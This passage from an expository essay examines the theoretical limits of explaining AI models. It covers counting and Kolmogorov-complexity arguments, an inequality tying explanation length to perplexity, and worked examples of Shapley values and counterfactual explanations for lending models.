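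But the number of weights is a poor measure of how much an explanation must leave out. A few lines of trigonometry account for most of what thousands of weights do in the modular addition network. Sarkar himself notes that physicists can predict how a fluid flows with equations that ignore its individual molecules. How much an explanation can safely omit depends on whether the model's computation follows a simpler pattern. For most of what a large language model does, nobody yet knows whether such a pattern exists.

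### When no rules can take the model's place

The redundancy argument begins with an explanation that determines the model's output for every input. Nobody has such an explanation for a large language model. The closest candidate is the substitute that Ameisen and colleagues built, but it is another learned model with millions of features and still uses the original's attention layers. Even for the smaller model, it matched only half of the harder tokens. If an answer had ten such tokens and the errors were independent, the substitute would reproduce it about once in a thousand attempts. Writing the features as code would not help, because nobody could follow a program with millions of conditions.

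So the argument gives no reason to stop using language models for open-ended writing or conversation, where there is no readable program to use instead, and no reason to stop trying to explain them. The discovery about the Russian answers was useful because it revealed a fault in the training data, which did not require the researchers to predict anything else the model would do. Sarkar observes that people usually build useful models before they can explain them, and that most uses have low stakes. The stakes are low for autocomplete or film recommendations, but higher for a model that helps to diagnose patients.

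For narrow tasks, the argument for rule-based systems still holds. A calculator adds 36 and 59 more reliably than Claude does, whichever method Claude uses. Readable models already predict loan repayment, so a bank cannot justify using a language model for loan decisions on the grounds that no set of rules can do other tasks, such as writing poems.

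## When a short and faithful explanation can exist: the mathematical results

Nobody has found a short and complete explanation of a large language model. Researchers may not have looked in the right way yet, or there may be none to find. Mathematics can settle part of this question, because an explanation is a text and the number of short texts is limited.

### Counting descriptions

A function that takes the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and gives a yes or a no has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. It can give either result for each input, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 128 characters allows only about 5 × 10²¹⁰ texts of up to 100 characters. Even if each text described a different function, fewer than one function in 10⁹⁷ would have a description that short.

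A list of all 1,024 results always describes the function exactly and takes 1,024 bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions are shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list. The list fits into 147 characters for ten questions, but it takes about 150,000 characters for 20 questions and about 153 million for 30.

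The functions that models learn in practice are not typical, though. In a typical function, the result for one set of answers gives no clue to the result for any other. A program trained on half of the 1,024 results would have to guess the rest and would get about half of them right. So a model that does well on new cases must have found some regularity. That regularity may take few words to describe, like "yes if at least six of the ten answers are yes", or it may need a long description, like English spelling, which has so many exceptions that a full account fills a book. Counting shows that a short exact explanation often doesn't exist, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has one.

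### Complexity and perplexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. One line of code can print "01" repeated a million times, so this text of two million characters has a small complexity. A long series of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. No program can calculate the complexity of every text.

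Mathematicians define the complexity of a function in the same way. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation with no errors must be at least as complex as the model it explains. This follows almost directly from the definition, because an explanation that determines every output is itself a program that computes the same function as the model. An explanation that only has to be right for inputs that occur in practice can be shorter.

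*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) connects the length of an explanation to the model's performance, measured by perplexity. If a model gave probability *Q* to the correct output, its perplexity is 1/*Q*. A model that gave the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing at random among eight options. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, so the model was three bits short of certainty.

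### The inequality and its proof

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every output, as precisely as anyone likes. Let *x* be an input, *y* the right output, *C*(*y* | *x*) the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*, and ℓ the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with *x*. Then

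−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The same holds for averages over many inputs. So if the right outputs are complex, either the model predicts them badly or its explanation is long. Suzuki and Wang describe this as a "quadrilemma": a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together.

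The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints *y*:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability of each possible output.
2. Lay the outputs side by side on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability.
3. Pick out *y* by writing down enough binary digits to identify a point inside its segment.

Suppose the outputs A, B and C have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. B's segment runs from 0.5 to 0.75, and the two binary digits "10" are enough to identify it. In general, identifying a segment takes about −log₂ *Q* digits. The explanation followed by these digits is a program for *y*, so together they cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for marking where the explanation ends.

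The proof doesn't depend on where the explanation came from, so it also applies to a short set of rules that someone wrote without looking at any model, as long as the rules determine a probability for every output. When the right outputs are complex enough, no short set of rules can predict them well, so none can replace a good model.

### How strong the bound is

The bound is weak for a single output. A program can always store the output and print it, so *C*(*y* | *x*) is never much more than the length of *y*, which is one bit for a loan decision and less than eight bits for a chess move.

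A 500-word answer from a language model has about 2,300 letters, or 16,100 bits at seven bits per letter. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer itself, which takes two minutes to read, and it usually requires a shorter one. Suppose the shortest program for the answer has 4,600 bits and the model's log perplexity is 2,300 bits. The explanation then needs about 2,300 bits, or 330 characters, before subtracting the constant. The required explanation can be longer for images, since an uncompressed colour picture with a million pixels has 24 million bits.

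The definitions also allow a long list of inputs to count as one input, and all their outputs as one output. This makes the bound stronger, because a single explanation then has to cover the whole list. For a typical function of 20 yes-or-no questions, the full list of outputs has a complexity of about a million bits. A model that always gets them right has a log perplexity of zero, so its explanation needs about 150,000 characters, as in the counting argument.

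But a million coin tosses are just as complex, and "heads and tails are equally likely" is a completely faithful explanation of the best possible model. That model's log perplexity is a million bits, which accounts for the whole bound. So complexity that is only noise, like some of the complexity in the Florida re-arrest records, doesn't make explanations long.

Human writing contains both noise and regularities, and nobody can calculate how long a description of the regularities would have to be. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their conclusion about language models depends on a hypothesis. They point out that no program wrote text well enough before large language models did. That is some evidence that no short program can write well enough, but there may be one that nobody has found.

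Another weakness is the constant, which in the proof is more than three times the length of the program that reads the explanation. If the explanation is in ordinary English, that program has to interpret English, and the programs that do this well are language models billions of bits long. The inequality would then set no limit for any output, or list of outputs, shorter than that program.

### Short is not the same as intelligible

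Length still matters, because people can't use an explanation they can't finish reading. The published weights of a language model, with the code that runs them, are a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading English around the clock takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A small model with 7 billion weights has 28 billion bits even at four bits per weight, so reading them at that rate would take about seven years.

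A short explanation can be just as useless. The endgame table for queen against rook has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can calculate all of it, but that program would not have helped the masters in Toronto. The code that trained the modular addition network, together with its random seeds, is a short and exact description of the finished network, because running it reproduces every weight. But the code contains nothing about the circle and cosines that the network uses to add.

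*Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on a computational complexity blog, gives a more extreme example. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Computers could then find the smallest circuit for planning the shortest round trip through a set of cities, but people would still have "no clue why that circuit works". The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that computers could then also find the shortest proof that the circuit works. People might not understand the proof, but software could check it, and the same method would answer other questions about the circuit.

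Suzuki and Wang's result also does not rule out partial explanations, because it covers only explanations that determine every probability exactly. For example, "You would have been accepted with debts of €4,800" determines very little about a lender's model, so the inequality does not apply to that explanation. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

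### Sharing out a score

One of the most widely used partial explanations, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs with a formula from game theory. The share of each input is its Shapley value. Suppose a lender only records whether an applicant's income and savings are high or low, the four possible combinations are equally common, and a score of 2.5 or more means acceptance. Here are two models the lender might use:

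| Income | Savings | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 7 | 7 |
| high | low | 2 | 3 |
| low | high | 1 | 2 |
| low | low | 0 | −2 |

Model 2 is additive. It starts at −2 and adds 5 for high income and 4 for high savings. Model 1 adds 2 for high income and 1 for high savings, plus an interaction term of 4 if both are high.

Clara has high income and high savings. To explain her score of 7 under Model 1, the method starts from the average score, 2.5. Applicants with high income average 4.5, so adding her income raises the figure by 2, and then adding her savings raises it by 2.5. If her savings are added first, they raise it by 1.5, and her income then raises it by 3. The method averages each feature's increases over the two orders, which gives 2.5 for income and 2 for savings.

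With more inputs, it averages over every possible order. If there are *d* inputs, and *v*(*J*) is the average output when only the inputs in the set *J* have the applicant's values, the share of input *j* is

Φⱼ = Σ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! × (*v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*)),

where the sum runs over all sets *J* that leave out *j*.

Model 2 gives Clara the same explanation as Model 1, 2.5 for income and 2 for savings. But if she spent her savings, Model 1 would refuse her and Model 2 would still accept her. The explanation is calculated correctly for both models, but she can't tell from it whether she would still be accepted.

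### When Shapley values recover the model

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) showed in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* how Shapley values lose information about interactions between inputs. Any function can be written as a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on, and Shapley values divide each interaction term equally among the inputs involved. For Clara under Model 1, the terms are 2 for income, 1.5 for savings and 1 for the combination. Half of the 1 goes to each input, which gives the 2.5 and 2 above. An input can even get a share of zero because its interactions cancel out.

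They then defined explanations that list each interaction of up to *n* inputs separately. If the model has no interactions of more than *n* inputs, these explanations recover its terms exactly. Ordinary Shapley values have *n* = 1, so they recover additive models without interactions, even when the terms are nonlinear. This holds for the usual version of SHAP even when the inputs are correlated.

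The drawback is that a model with 30 inputs can have over a billion terms, and interactions among many inputs are hard to measure. In a test with artificial functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could detect a seven-way interaction but could not measure it precisely even with a million samples. The pneumonia model has only terms for single inputs and pairs of inputs, so *n* = 2 would recover it, but a doctor can already read those terms.

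A function with high-order interactions can still be easy to explain. For example, the rule "yes if an odd number of the ten answers are yes" is short, but it is a single ten-way interaction, and its Shapley values are ten equal shares that don't reveal the rule. Bordt and von Luxburg give a practical example, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar past cases and gives the majority answer among them. It had very high interaction in their tests, but a user can understand a decision by looking at those cases. So when Shapley values fail, a different kind of explanation may still work.

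### What an explanation lets people rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, looked at several kinds of explanation together. The first version of their paper appeared in August 2025, and they revised it in November 2026 with a new definition of "informative". They start from what a person already knows about the model, for example that it is a decision tree. The person then sees the model's output for one case and an explanation of it. The explanation is informative if it rules out some combination of outputs on other cases that was possible before. They proved the following:

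| Explanation of one output | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the output changes with each input) | differentiable functions in general | functions whose slopes are limited and cannot change quickly |
| Shapley values | trees of any depth, and additive models built from them | trees of limited depth |
| A rule that holds for most of the cases it describes | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
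| A rule that holds for all the cases it describes | | trees of any depth |
| Some case with a different output | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| The nearest case with a different output | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The second row's entry on additive models is compatible with Bordt and von Luxburg's result, because Shapley values recover an additive model's term for income only at the applicant's own income. An applicant who earns €2,500 learns the height of the income curve at €2,500 but nothing certain about €2,501, because a curve built from trees of unlimited depth can jump anywhere. For the explanation to tell her about other incomes, the model must be additive and also known to be reasonably smooth or simple.

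Günther and colleagues also proved that any finite number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative when taken together. Their standard is very strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. By the same standard, a deep tree's outputs for a thousand applicants reveal nothing about its output for the next one, yet people reasonably rely on such tests. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only highly probable to future work.

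The positive results can be of equally little practical use. A decision tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 end points, each with its own output. Another case with a different output proves only that one more end point is in use, which counts as informative but would not help an applicant.

They advise giving people information about the model along with the explanation. Suppose Lender B tells Anna that it would have accepted her with debts of €4,800. This doesn't guarantee that it would also have accepted her with debts of €4,700. If the lender adds that lower debts never reduce a score, Anna knows that she would also have been accepted with any smaller debt. She doesn't need to know anything else about the model, even if the rest of it is very complicated.

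### Does explainable AI work only when nobody needs it?

Von Luxburg, who worked on both studies, gave a talk on this problem at a conference in 2023. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, took the talk to mean that researchers can prove their methods work in simple cases where nobody needs explanations, but that any guarantees for complicated models are of little use. Von Luxburg compared this to the search for guarantees about programs that sort data into groups, which required such strong assumptions that anyone could have seen the groups by looking at the data.

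The results on Shapley values fit this remark. Shapley values recover a model whose terms someone could have read directly, but a deep tree can give the same values for one person while treating other people in almost any way. Günther and colleagues similarly conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it is already simple.

But people can need an explanation even of a simple model. COMPAS may be little more than a weighted sum, but defendants can't read it because the company keeps it secret. A few facts about the form of such a model and an explanation of one score could tell a defendant a good deal.

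The last row of the table is a stronger exception. A tree with a million end points is far too big to read, but a computer can measure the distance from an applicant to each end point and find the nearest one with a different output. The explanation "Nobody closer to you than this gets a different answer" is then short, true and informative, even though the model is not simple. Such a guarantee is much harder to obtain for a large neural network, and commonly used programs search only for a fairly close case with a different output.
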